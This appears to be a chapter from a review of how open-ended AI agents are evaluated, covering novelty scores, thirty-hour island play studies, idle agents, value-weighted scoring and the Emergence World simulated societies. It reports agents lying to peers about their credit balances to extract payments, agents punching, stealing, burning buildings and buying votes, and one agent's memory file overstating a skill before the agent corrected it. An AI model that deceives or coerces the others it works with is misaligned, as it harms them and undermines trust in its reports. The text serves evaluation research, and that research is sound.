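The two conditions together rule out the noisy television. Ordinary static stops being novel once the observer knows its statistics. If the television keeps switching to a random new kind of static, the observer keeps being surprised, but seeing the earlier kinds doesn't help them predict the next one.

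All three village agents also fail the test. The builder and the idler soon become predictable. The wanderer is harder to predict in any one run, but once the observer has learned that it completes each achievement half the time, its later runs are no more surprising than its earlier ones, as is also true of static.

Whether behaviour is new, and whether it can be learned from, depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs new but could not learn from them, an engineering student could learn from them, and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them. The way the observer measures error also determines which features matter, so it functions much like a behaviour descriptor.

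No finite run can prove that surprises will continue forever, so Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be open-ended for a limited period. They put the limit at about a month for AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, because after that its new abilities began to level off.

### Do automatic novelty scores agree with people?

Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, checked several automatic measures against human ratings. They gave language-model agents ten machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, a website where entrants build programs that make predictions from data. Each run lasted at most eight hours and ten attempts. An attempt began with a new plan and ended when the code ran and earned a valid score.

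Three trained annotators rated 300 attempts from 0 (routine) to 4 (a fundamental rethinking of the problem), judging each against the agent's earlier attempts in the same run. The table shows how closely some of the automatic measures followed the human ratings.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.732 |
| Distance from the most similar earlier attempt | 0.637 |
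| Share of concepts not used before | 0.508 |
| Average distance from all earlier attempts | 0.503 |
| Cost of adding the attempt to a graph of similar attempts | −0.329 |

The distances came from an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. The distance from the most similar earlier attempt is Lehman and Stanley's formula with k = 1, and it did clearly better than the average distance from all earlier attempts. The graph measure came out negative because it gives higher scores to attempts that resemble many earlier ones, so it partly measured familiarity. An evaluator who picked it without checking would have tended to reward repetition.

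For each competition, Bhushan and colleagues also compared the agents' solutions with 877 to 3,747 public human solutions. GPT-5 scored how much each agent solution differed from the most similar human ones, again from 0 to 4.

| Source of the solutions | Average novelty |
|---|---|
| Agents using GPT-5 | 1.42 |
| Agents using Qwen3-32B, in the same harness | 0.84 |
| Human gold medallists | 0.74 |
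| Human silver medallists | 0.52 |
| Human bronze medallists | 0.29 |

Human medallists with more novel solutions tended to win better medals. The GPT-5 agents' solutions were almost twice as novel as those of the gold medallists, but only 21% of the agents' runs were good enough for any medal. Within runs, increases in novelty from one attempt to the next had practically no correlation with increases in performance. In a competition to identify diseases in cassava leaves, one agent found a highly original approach by its fourth attempt, then kept refining it but got the same accuracy six times in a row.

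The comparison with medallists probably overstates the agents' relative novelty. The medal-winning solutions in the sample were made after each competition had closed, when their creators could study other entries, so some resemblance to other human work was likely. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and newer models may turn original ideas into results more often. The study's main lesson for evaluators is that novelty and usefulness don't always go together. A novelty score alone would have ranked the GPT-5 agents well above the medallists, whose solutions performed better.

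### Agents that start to repeat themselves

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) measures novelty on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. People set up the agents and can steer them, but nothing on the site defines a successful post. The study uses 13.5 million posts and comments collected from January to June 2026 and focuses on 30,076 agents that posted regularly.

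They turned each post into an embedding and calculated two scores for each agent every week. One was the average distance between the agent's own posts. The other was again a nearest-neighbour score, the average distance from each of the agent's posts to the five most similar posts by other agents. Identical posts are 0 apart, and two unrelated Reddit posts are about 0.89 apart.

| Average distance | Moltbook agents | Reddit users |
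|---|---|---|
| Between an author's own posts in a week | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| From the five most similar posts by others | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The agents' posts also became more alike over time, which Lai and colleagues call semantic collapse. During an agent's first four weeks, the distance between its own posts fell by about 0.013 a week, while Reddit users showed no such decline. The evidence that agents grew more like one another is weaker. The distance between agents fell by only about 0.002 a week on average, and fewer than half of the agents followed for at least four weeks had a downward trend.

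Some agents resisted the collapse, with about 13% ranking in the top fifth on both measures. Lai and colleagues therefore interviewed 11 owners of agents with high or typical novelty and surveyed 53 owners of relatively distinctive ones. Among those surveyed, 69% of owners whose agents had varied output said they judged their agent by its originality, compared with 39% of the others. Owners of the varied agents did not adjust them significantly more often, but of those who had made a change, 39% had most recently altered the model settings, tools or sources of information, compared with 6% of the others.

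In the interviews, one owner described giving his agent books and long conversations on many subjects, saying "I gave my agent a library card". Another started his agent on food affordability and broadened the subject to finance when the replies became repetitive. Owners of the most distinctive agents tended to supply material from their own lives and interests, including theology and slug biology.

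These are plausible ways to keep an agent's output varied, but the study can't show that they work. Lai and colleagues picked owners by how novel their agents already were, the agents ran on different models, and some owners may have written posts themselves. The survey groups were also small (35 and 18 people).

Low novelty was not always a failure. One owner said he wanted consistency so that he would "not get unpleasant surprises". An agent with a narrow job will write similar posts and score low even if it does the job perfectly.

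### Can an agent get novelty cheaply?

An agent can often earn a high novelty score by doing something pointless. Lehman and Stanley showed this by removing two outer walls from their hard maze. Robots could then wander into empty space and end up somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze, and novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs. Bhushan and colleagues got a similar result when they compared agents' solutions with human solutions to a different competition. The mismatched solutions averaged 2.39 for novelty, while GPT-5's solutions earned 1.42 on the right tasks. They take the gap as evidence that the agents were not just being different at random. That seems fair, but the gap also means that the easiest way to raise the score is to ignore the task.

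Harm can also be an easy way to score as novel. If no earlier agent destroyed a building, an agent that burns down the mill has done something new. A novelty score would reward the fire if its behaviour descriptor included the number of buildings left, but a descriptor based only on places visited would not record it.

Lehman and Stanley reply that most worlds limit the easy ways to be different. A two-legged robot can fall over in only so many ways, and once the search has tried them all, the robot has to stay upright to do anything new. They also point out that when the maze had no outer walls, rewarding closeness to the goal did no better than rewarding novelty, and solved the maze in 2 of 100 runs. But this defends novelty as a search method, and an evaluator can use measures other than novelty and closeness to a goal. Their first point is also weakest for open-ended sandboxes, which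 usually offer many easy ways to be different.

Evaluators can instead combine novelty with another requirement. Bhushan and colleagues counted only attempts that ran and produced a valid score, and measured usefulness separately. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) has people guide the search, partly because novelty search gets lost in unrestricted worlds. Hughes and colleagues' requirement that output be learnable excludes pure noise but not harm, since a new way to break into a computer can be surprising and instructive.

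That is a reason for an evaluator looking for risks to measure novelty, as long as a high score isn't treated as good performance. Someone with ten thousand trajectories and time to read fifty could use novelty to pick out the runs least like the others, whether the agent built an ingenious bridge or burned down a mill. Choosing some of the fifty at random would also be wise, because the descriptor may leave out whatever went wrong.

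## How is an agent scored when it is given no task at all?

An agent without a task can't pass or fail, but an evaluator can still record what it chooses to do, for evidence of its inclinations, or test it afterwards, for evidence of what it has learned. The two can easily differ. An agent may spend a whole day drawing shapes on the ground and never find out how to climb, or it may learn to climb in its first hour and not do it again.

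### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos and colleagues at MIT measured both in their island study. They put thirteen copies of the same agent, each on its own identical simulated island, for thirty hours. The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running Claude Opus 4.7. Each island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and several flat-topped hills, the tallest called the Spire. The agents received text descriptions of these objects, but no images, and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. Throwing the rock hard enough produced new cubes, a rule the designers hid for the agents to find.

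Each agent kept its memory in text files, mainly one for events and one for knowledge and techniques. Every hour, the software returned the island to its starting state and cleared the agent's conversation, so only the files carried over. In runs without these resets, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops, so the thirty hours of activity depended partly on the resets.

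Nobody suggested an activity, but the agents were encouraged to do something. Whenever one stopped, it received an automatic message to continue "doing whatever you want to do", and the main prompt described the agent as curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without that description and with a much shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. But these agents still had a memory template with instructions to write down hypotheses and what would confirm or refute them, which alone could lead an agent to experiment.

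### A catalogue of activities

Cloos and colleagues watched replays of their runs and listed the activities they saw. The list covers building, ground patterns, sport, climbing and experiments, with narrower entries such as "tower" and "bowling". Claude Opus 4.7 then read the transcripts and assigned every stretch of at least five minutes to an entry, or to resting or file-keeping. Separately, it read each agent's final memory files and noted which activities the agent had recorded.

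The thirteen agents developed different habits from the same start. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in hour 2 and the latest in hour 30. Four built a tower at least ten blocks high. In 25 consecutive sessions, Agent 12 drew figures on the ground, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat, and it never stepped onto a raised platform.

Agents running other models took up a much narrower range of activities. Five ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, and five ran Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded a ground pattern. The GPT-5.5 agents also spent more of their time resting or editing files. The model and the harness changed together, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the difference. The count from memory files also misses anything an agent did but didn't write down, and the GPT-5.5 agents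 wrote less.

A fixed list limits how much variety an evaluator can see. Agent 12's anchor, butterfly and sailboat all fall under "drawing", so they count as one activity. When an agent's count stops rising, the agent may have run out of ideas or may have already done everything on the list. Choosing a behaviour descriptor for novelty search poses the same problem, except that here the list also merges any activity shorter than five minutes into the one before or after it.

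Offering a fixed choice is simpler. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters for the agent to open. One room's letters concern interests the model has said it has, and the others hold coding problems, repetitive chores and criticism of the agent. An evaluator can compare the agent's choices with its stated interests without interpreting a thirty-hour record. But the agent can only choose among the four rooms, whereas the island agents invented their own activities.

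### Ratings for signs of play

Cloos and colleagues also asked whether the agents were playing. They took four signs of play from earlier work on people and animals: rules and challenges that the player invents, activities that the player repeats with changes, make-believe, and goals that the player readily alters or drops. One agent placed eight cubes around a monument and tried to hop all the way around without touching the ground. Another hung the ring on a hill as a basketball hoop.

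A model judge, Claude Opus 5, rated episodes from 0 to 100 on each sign, using written examples as a guide. For invented rules, moving a ball towards a target scores 0, while requiring exactly three bounces before each attempt scores 50. Talking about a game earned an agent nothing unless it also acted in the world. The judge compared ten-hour records from three Claude models with the names removed. On every sign, Opus 4.7's total was about five times that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

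These totals add up every episode's score, so they mix how playful the behaviour was with how much of it there was. For example, twenty episodes rated 50 would total 1,000, while five rated a perfect 100 would total 500.

In a separate analysis, a model judge found 682 playful episodes in the full thirty-hour runs. Opus 4.7 averaged about 38 per agent, Kimi K2.6 about 22 and GPT-5.5 about 15. The models with narrow activity lists therefore also played, under this definition, but less often. The judge rated only behaviour, and Cloos and colleagues leave open whether the agents experienced anything like fun.

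One episode also shows the risk of scoring agents by their own notes. Agent 10 recorded that it had juggled two blocks for ten flawless cycles, and built a monument to celebrate. It then tried for fifty cycles and apparently completed them in 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall, so the agent realised that it had been catching the blocks before they left its reach. It cancelled the record, fixed the timing and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. An evaluator who read only its memory file before the correction would have credited it with a skill it didn't yet have.

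### Goals set afterwards

After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each agent four goals, with one hour and a fresh island for each. Thirteen new agents with empty memory files attempted the same goals.

| Goal | Result compared | Experienced agents | Fresh agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | Built more than two | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Get objects onto the Spire | Average number of objects | 10.3 | 3.5 |
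| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | Failed | 3 of 13 | More than half |
| Build the tallest single tower | Height | Similar | Similar |

The first goal is a good test of what the agents had discovered. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so building a third requires making more cubes with the rock. Almost all the experienced agents had found that technique during their thirty hours. Some fresh agents could still catch up during the test, including one that discovered the technique and built five towers.

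Both groups used the same model weights and differed only in their memory files, so the gains are evidence of learning, which a catalogue of activities can't provide. The gains don't show that agents learn more from free play than they would from practice, because no group spent thirty hours on assigned exercises.

The result also depends on which goals are chosen. In the invented village, a later test of one of the builder's 2 achievements would favour the builder, while an errand to the most remote of the 8 places would probably favour the wanderer. The island goals involved stacking, throwing and climbing, which many of the agents had already been doing, so those goals are a weaker test of whether the agents had learned anything useful for an unrelated task.

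*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) measured what players learned separately from which goals they chose. It compared 175 people with five models in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player picked one of six potions and tried to work out its recipe. A surprise test then covered all six, plus two new potions whose recipes a player could infer from the others. Without that test, a player who learned one easy recipe and kept repeating it would appear to have mastered the game.

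People gradually learned to make various potions, and their choices varied from person to person. Most models either kept using one recipe they had found or performed poorly, and repeated runs of the same model varied little. The thirteen island agents diverged much more, perhaps because they had a richer world and thirty hours of their own notes to build on. Molinaro and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in the main experiment, although prompting several models to reason step by step helped only to a limited extent.

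### Deleting one memory at a time

The tests show that something in the memory files helped, but not which part. To find out, Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of one technique or belief from an agent's files, then compared the edited agent with the original over five one-hour runs on each goal.

Erasing the cube-making technique from Agent 2's files reduced its average from six towers to two, the number that the original cubes allow. Its scores on the other three goals did not change. This is much stronger evidence of learning than an agent's note that it has learned something, because the ability disappeared along with the text.

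A second deletion concerned a technique that the designers had not known about and so could not have included in a list of tasks written in advance. Six of the thirteen agents discovered that a block thrown during a jump picks up some of the jump's speed and flies much higher. GPT-5.5 had added this effect, without being asked to, while writing the simulator's code. Agent 1 noticed it when a block rose to about 32 units instead of the expected 26. It correctly predicted that a block thrown during a fall would peak lower than one thrown while standing. In the test, the blocks peaked at about 16 and 20 units respectively.

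With that technique erased, Agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire in the other test, apparently because it went back to carrying and placing them, which was slower but more reliable. Correct knowledge can therefore lower a score if it leads an agent to choose the wrong method.

False beliefs did more obvious damage. Agent 7 had recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Erasing this belief significantly increased the height of its tallest tower. On the study's companion website, Cloos and colleagues say a false belief about placing blocks cut one agent's tower count to about a tenth. Agent 12 wrote in its notes that jumping was useless for climbing, labelled the claim "verified", and told itself not to waste time trying. It never climbed a platform in its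 thirty hours or in the tests.

Such beliefs help explain why experienced agents did not clearly do better than fresh ones when the goal was to build the tallest tower. Two experienced agents built towers of only four blocks, fewer than any fresh agent used. An hour may also have been enough for fresh agents to learn everything they needed for this goal.

The deletions involved only three agents, which Cloos and colleagues selected, and each set of five runs repeated a test of the same memory. They show that particular notes caused particular changes in these agents, but not how often thirty hours of free activity leaves an agent with a harmful belief.

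### Do other agents do as much when left alone?

Many agents do very little when given no task. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models folders of invented records from public services, such as a city's budget proposals and a hospital's staffing plans. The folders contained work to do, including pending reviews and inconsistent figures. With prompts such as "Do what you want", the agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. Explicitly asking for a summary raised the latter rate to 86.0%, although half of those runs never opened the records.

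By their definition, 80.3% of the open-ended runs were idle, meaning the agent wrote no file and kept running until it reached the 50-turn limit or ran out of time. Unlike an agent standing still in a village, these agents spent most of their turns reading, often files they had already read. A coverage measure would have given many of these runs a high score, while a count of finished documents gives them zero. Some agents may also have been waiting for help. In 32.4% of the runs, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction, but the software gave it no way to ask for one.

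Most of the ten models were much smaller or older than Opus 4.7, their runs were far shorter than thirty hours, and their folders were less inviting than an island with objects to throw. Any of these differences could explain why they did less. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on at least one pending problem in 87% of its runs when told to look at the files and see what needed doing. In 35% of those runs, it also wrote a file that contradicted the records.

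Judging the value of such output is harder than recording what an agent did. Four people agreed closely (kappa 0.88) when they labelled individual turns from an earlier set of runs, in a sandbox without the records. Kappa fell to 0.36 when people rated how substantial the output of the public-service runs was. Kozachek and Srivastava therefore checked the agents' figures against the records instead of relying on quality ratings. Only 9.3% of the open-ended runs produced a file with correct, checkable content and no errors.

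Agents that did more were not always better, either. Apertus-8B, an open model, produced something in 90.0% of its runs, but wrote only filler in 51.7%. A European university used the test to choose an assistant to advise applicants, a job for which an agent that waits for instructions was safer. It picked Mistral-Small-2603, one of the least productive models, because none of the files it wrote contradicted the records or consisted of filler.

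*OpenLife* (2026) reports a similar lack of initiative among six agents on the chat platform Discord. They mostly reacted to people and to one another. However, each agent's unprompted writing became easier to tell apart from the others'.

### Agents with a memory but no world

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents much less to work with than an island. They could store notes and send messages to a human operator, but had nothing else to act on. The prompt told them that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Six models had three runs each, with ten cycles of activity per run, and three patterns recurred:

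- In seven runs, the agents gave themselves projects. One designed an algorithm based on the trails that ants leave.
- In four runs, the agents experimented on their own behaviour. One predicted its first action in the next cycle and got it wrong.
- In seven runs, the agents wrote philosophy about their own nature.

OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 took up a project in every run, while Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in every run. Grok 4 produced one run of each kind. Three runs per model are too few to establish a fixed character, and the prompt's mention of "continuous exploration" was already a nudge. An agent with only a notebook also has few subjects besides itself. Later Opus agents that had cubes to stack spent much of their time stacking them, so behavior probably depends on the surroundings as well as the model.

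Szeider then asked all six models to rate all 18 records for signs of conscious experience, from 1 (none) to 10 (a level comparable to a human's). Each model received each record as if it were the model's own history. The same records got scores from 1 to 9 depending on the rater, and the correlation between raters was only 0.23. GPT-5's ratings averaged 1.6 and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 6.9.

The models agreed more about which records to score highest. Five of the six gave their highest or joint-highest average to the records of Claude Sonnet 4, and the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated them only slightly below those of Opus 4.1. An absolute score on this scale therefore depends heavily on the rater, even where comparisons between agents are fairly stable. Agreement among the models doesn't show that their ratings are right, because nobody has an independent measure of an agent's experience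 to check them against.

Nachkov and colleagues required their agent, which used the small model Qwen3-4B, to state a task for itself at the start of each run. It completed its chosen tasks very well, but they were mostly familiar programming exercises: a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognising square numbers. The researchers described the results in words and gave no score.

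Scoring an agent by the share of its self-chosen tasks that it completes would reward it for choosing easy ones. An agent that writes its tenth calculator would score higher than one that attempts something difficult and fails. Nachkov and colleagues suggest better criteria, including whether tasks are suitably difficult and build on earlier ones. When a user asked the researchers' agent for more novelty, the next task changed, but the agent didn't save the request and soon lost it.

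### Scoring agents against assigned values

Another approach is to give an agent values instead of a task and score how well its behaviour fits them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, did this in a simulated home. They used seven values, including physical security, pleasure, achievement and stewardship, which means looking after one's surroundings. Each agent received a persona, a list of weights that set the importance of each value. For a whole run, the score is

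value gain = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₇g₇

Here wᵢ is the weight of value i, and gᵢ is a model judge's score from 0 to 10 for how much the run advanced that value. Suppose a persona weights stewardship at 0.8 and novelty at 0.2. A run spent tidying might score 6 for stewardship and 1 for novelty, for a value gain of 5.0. A run spent trying out toys might score 1 for stewardship and 6 for novelty, for a value gain of 2.0. As with a weighted task list, swapping the weights would reverse the ranking.

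The second measure, preference alignment, ignores how much the agent achieved. The judge guesses the agent's priorities from its actions, and a rank correlation compares them with the assigned ones. The third measure counts the different types of action. Zhang and colleagues compared their own system, ValuePlanner, with four others, including these two:

| System | Value gain | Preference alignment | Types of action |
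|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, which decides one step at a time | 7.60 | 0.81 | 7.3 |
| D2A, which plans around simulated desires | 11.91 | 0.75 | 10.1 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.08 | 0.80 | 16.1 |

Preference alignment barely separates the systems, and the one with the lowest value gain comes out slightly ahead. That makes sense because an agent could water one plant, stop, and still appear to have the right priorities. Value gain separates the systems much better, but ValuePlanner scores high partly because it includes a critic that revises its plans to maximise the same weighted sum that value gain measures.

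Human checks gave the judge some support. Thirteen people compared pairs of runs, and their preferences correlated strongly with the judge's value-gain scores. In another test, people who read ValuePlanner's runs guessed the persona's priorities much better than chance. But value gain doesn't fully capture coherence, which Zhang and colleagues set out to measure. Removing the step in which ValuePlanner revises its plan after each success raised the average value gain from 17.08 to 18.30, a small change compared with the spread between runs. They argue that the revisions still make behaviour more coherent, with fewer wasted trips, and that the score misses this.

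Assigned values are also instructions, even if they let the agent choose its own activities. To find out whether they influence the agent, an evaluator has to change them and keep everything else the same. When Zhang and colleagues did this, a pleasure-seeking persona led the agent to choose leisure, while a stewardship persona led it to clean. In the island runs, the main agents, whose prompt called them curious, were about as varied in their activities as agents without that description. Without this comparison, a judge could easily have credited the variety to the prompt.

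## How is a whole society of agents scored?

Agents that share a world can help, rob or govern one another, so an evaluator can score the group as well as its members. The most detailed attempt so far is Emergence World, a 2026 simulation of five small societies with eleven indicators of how each fared. The societies' ranking depended on the indicator, and two measures of safety gave conflicting results for the society that looked safest.

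Earlier simulations mostly looked for a resemblance to human society. In 2023, Stanford researchers put 25 agents in a simulated town called Smallville for 48 hours to see whether they would behave believably. According to Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), the agents made friends, met at a pub and, after a researcher suggested a Valentine's Day party, asked one another out. A year later, the start-up Altera put over a thousand agents in Minecraft for Project Sid, according to DeepTech's *AI治理一座城市，15天会发生什么？* (2026). Altera looked for signs of civilisation, such as specialised jobs, markets and the beginnings of religion. Each project used models from a single developer, so neither could show how much a society depends on the model its agents run on.

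### Five worlds, four models

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five worlds that differed only in their models. Each had ten agents, more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, for actions ranging from hugging to drafting laws. The rules were the same in every world, as were the ten roles, which included a scientist, a conflict mediator and a resource strategist. Four worlds ran on one model each, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed them, with three agents on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. Each world was meant to run for 15 days.

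The worlds had no overall goal, but their agents were under more pressure than a lone agent without a task. Each agent lost energy constantly and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits, and each agent started with three. It could earn more by describing its achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant, or it could beg or steal. The prompt told agents to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment", and each role had its own mission.

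The eleven indicators fall roughly into four groups:

- *Survival and safety.* One indicator counts the agents alive at the end, along with any new ones the agents vote to create. Another counts crimes, meaning successful uses of three tools: punching an agent, stealing credits and burning a building. A third covers "soft violations", which are wrongs committed through ordinary speech, such as lying or buying votes.
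- *Government.* These indicators are the share of votes in favour of proposals and the number of articles the agents add to their constitution.
- *Exploration.* A building or tool counts once at least three agents have used it, so one eccentric wanderer can't raise the score of a whole world. A separate indicator counts new tools that the agents write themselves.
- *Social and economic life.* These indicators cover public posts, declared relationships, how evenly the agents share credits and how fast credits change hands.

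The table gives the main results. The crime totals come from *Emergence World*, a blog post by Emergence AI, the company that ran the simulation. The other figures come from the paper.

| Indicator | Claude | Gemini | Grok | GPT-5-mini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors, out of 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Crimes | 0 | 683 | 183 | 2 | 352 |
| Verified deceptions | 18 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
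| Buildings visited by 3 or more agents | 88.2% | 94.1% | 64.7% | 23.5% | 100% |
| Tools used by 3 or more agents | 72.6% | 76.9% | 56.4% | 21.4% | 82.1% |
| New constitutional articles | 32 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Public posts | 249 | 281 | 18 | 12 | 360 |

The Claude agents passed many laws and all survived. The Gemini agents also all survived, but they fought and burned buildings throughout, and maintained elaborate shared stories that did not match the world's records. The Grok agents all died in about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents didn't do enough to stay alive and died within a week. Seven agents died in the mixed world, but it ranked highest on exploration and public writing.

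### Totals that depend on who is still alive

The Gemini world had nearly four times as many crimes as the Grok world, but it also lasted nearly four times as long, and both averaged about 46 crimes a day. A cumulative total makes a society look worse the longer it survives. The GPT-5-mini world had two crimes, and although its agents starved, that low count is a bit like the invented idler's clean record.

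The mixed world's crime total rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the agents had begun to restrain themselves. According to Emergence AI's blog post, seven of the ten agents had died, which would be a simpler explanation.

Some of the other scores look more precise than they are. The percentages for buildings seem to be based on a list of 17, and if so, the Gemini world beat the Claude world by one building. Inequality is measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 as one agent holds a larger share. The mixed world scored 0.59 and the Claude world 0.48. But the calculation covers only survivors, and the usual formula can't go above about 0.67 with three survivors, while it can reach 0.9 with ten. The measure of social bonds counts any declared relationship, including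 "rival", so a world full of rivals could score as well connected.

Akkil and colleagues consider a society healthy if 55% to 85% of votes are in favour, and treat anything higher as a sign of rubber-stamping. The Claude agents voted in favour 98% of the time. That may well be too agreeable, especially since their prompt told them not to support everything. But a proposal needed the support of seven of the ten agents, including its proposer, and passed automatically once six others voted for it. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, or 5.7 per proposal, so voting probably often closed before the last few agents could vote. The 55% floor is also odd, because a society whose proposals typically got 60% support would count as healthy while passing very little.

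Even the overall labels are debatable. The paper defines a world as "collapsed" if fewer than half its agents are still operating at some point before the 15 days end. The GPT-5-mini and mixed worlds meet that definition, as well as the Grok world. But the paper labels the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction without governance", a category it defines as having an intact population.

### No crimes and the most verified lies

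The agents in the Claude world never punched, stole or set fires, but they committed more verified deceptions than those in any other world. In nearly all of these deceptions, an agent with unspent credits told one colleague after another that it had none and would shut down unless somebody sent it one. Each agent's prompt included its current balance, so an honest mistake is unlikely. Andon Labs applies a similar standard to its vending machines, counting a false statement as a lie if the model had the true figure in its context.

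Measuring only crimes and survival would have missed the lies in the Claude world. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, reports that world's zero crimes and full population but not the lies, which Emergence AI's blog post had also left out.

The wording of the rules may explain much of the disagreement between the two indicators. The prompt called violence criminal and theft illegal, and the description of the arson tool called its use a criminal act. Akkil and colleagues also list deception as forbidden, but neither the prompt they publish nor the five founding articles of the constitution forbids it. The Claude agents may therefore have been very good at obeying explicit prohibitions but less honest when no rule required honesty. Running a world with "lying is illegal" added to the prompt would help to test this explanation.

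The totals don't show that Claude is the most dishonest model, either. The Claude world's 18 deceptions came from ten agents over the whole run, while the Grok world's four came in about four days, so both averaged roughly one a day. Repetition also inflates the counts, because a lie told to five colleagues counts five times. By the paper's estimate, the 29 statements originally flagged in the Claude world came from about six episodes.

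The Claude world had none of those flags in its first nine days but 29 by the end. This is a good argument for long runs, since a one-week test would have shown a peaceful society with no flags. It also counts against the paper's conclusion that the first week is enough to tell where a world is heading, which was roughly true of crime but not of deception.

### Checking the classifier against the records

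Akkil and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge to find deception, having it read all 70,489 logged actions in batches of 50. They then checked every statement it flagged against the worlds' records of payments, votes and other actions.

| World | Flagged | Verified | Not deception | Impossible to check | Declared experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
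| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Across all the worlds, fewer than half of the flags survived, including only 12 of the 28 in the mixed world and 5 of the 16 in the Gemini world. An evaluator who published the raw flags would have scored the mixed world almost the same as the Claude world.

Some of the judge's errors were systematic. It flagged true complaints about thefts and fires as fabrications. Because residents of a violent world have more to report, this kind of error will tend to make such worlds look more deceitful than they are. The judge also mistook vote-buying for lying, although an agent that openly offers credits for a vote is telling the truth.

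In the 11 "declared experiments", agents in the Claude world planned to publish claims they knew to be false, to see how the others would respond. These are harder to classify as deception. The paper leaves them out of the total and treats counting them as a matter of definition. That seems reasonable, and the Claude world has the most verified deceptions whether or not they are counted.

The audit is itself biased, because it can confirm only lies about things the software records. A model that lies about its bank balance will therefore look worse than one whose lies are too cryptic to check. In the Gemini world, half of the flagged statements were impossible to check. For example, an agent might boast that it had rewritten the ledger, which no tool allowed, and the records contain nothing to compare with that claim.

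Records can also show that a statement is false without showing that the speaker knew it. In the mixed world, one verified falsehood outside the main deception count was a claim about an agent called Lux, which did not exist. But the agents had proposed creating Lux, the town hall's system had marked the proposal as implemented, and two agents had published a welcome letter. Whoever spoke of Lux as real may have believed the town hall's record.

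Akkil and colleagues also found that agents attempted much more wrongdoing than they completed. The Grok agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times, but across all five worlds only two vote trades and no bribes went through. An evaluator studying what agents are inclined to do would look at the 25 offers, while one studying damage would look at the two completed trades. The crime indicator leaves out failed attempts.

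The deception counts are lower bounds. The judge received at most 300 characters of detail per action, some batches failed and were counted as innocent, and the judge came from the same model family as the agents in the Gemini world.

### Is safety a property of the population?

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's safety depends on its neighbours as well as its model. Their main evidence is the share of each model's actions that were violations, both in its own world and in the mixed one.

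| Model | Own world | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The three Grok agents committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions in the mixed world. At the rate in their own world, they would have committed about 105.

The change for Claude comes from a single agent, Kade. On the tenth day, after a Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home twice, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. The two Claude agents committed no other violations in 8,168 actions. Emergence AI describes this as Claude agents adopting coercive tactics, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Three acts of retaliation by one agent are weak evidence for these claims. If anything, the Claude agents were more honest in the mixed world, where the judge flagged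 four of their statements and none turned out to be a lie.

The Grok result has other possible explanations. In the Grok world, violence spread through retaliation from the first evening, when Blackbox punched Anchor and Anchor punched back. Flora robbed Anchor about an hour later. In the mixed world, Gemini ran both Anchor and Flora, so two of the three characters in that feud were no longer Grok agents. The comparison also sets the three characters Grok ran in the mixed world against all ten in the Grok world, including Anchor, whose role description calls for "physical confrontations". A fairer comparison would use the same three characters in both worlds.

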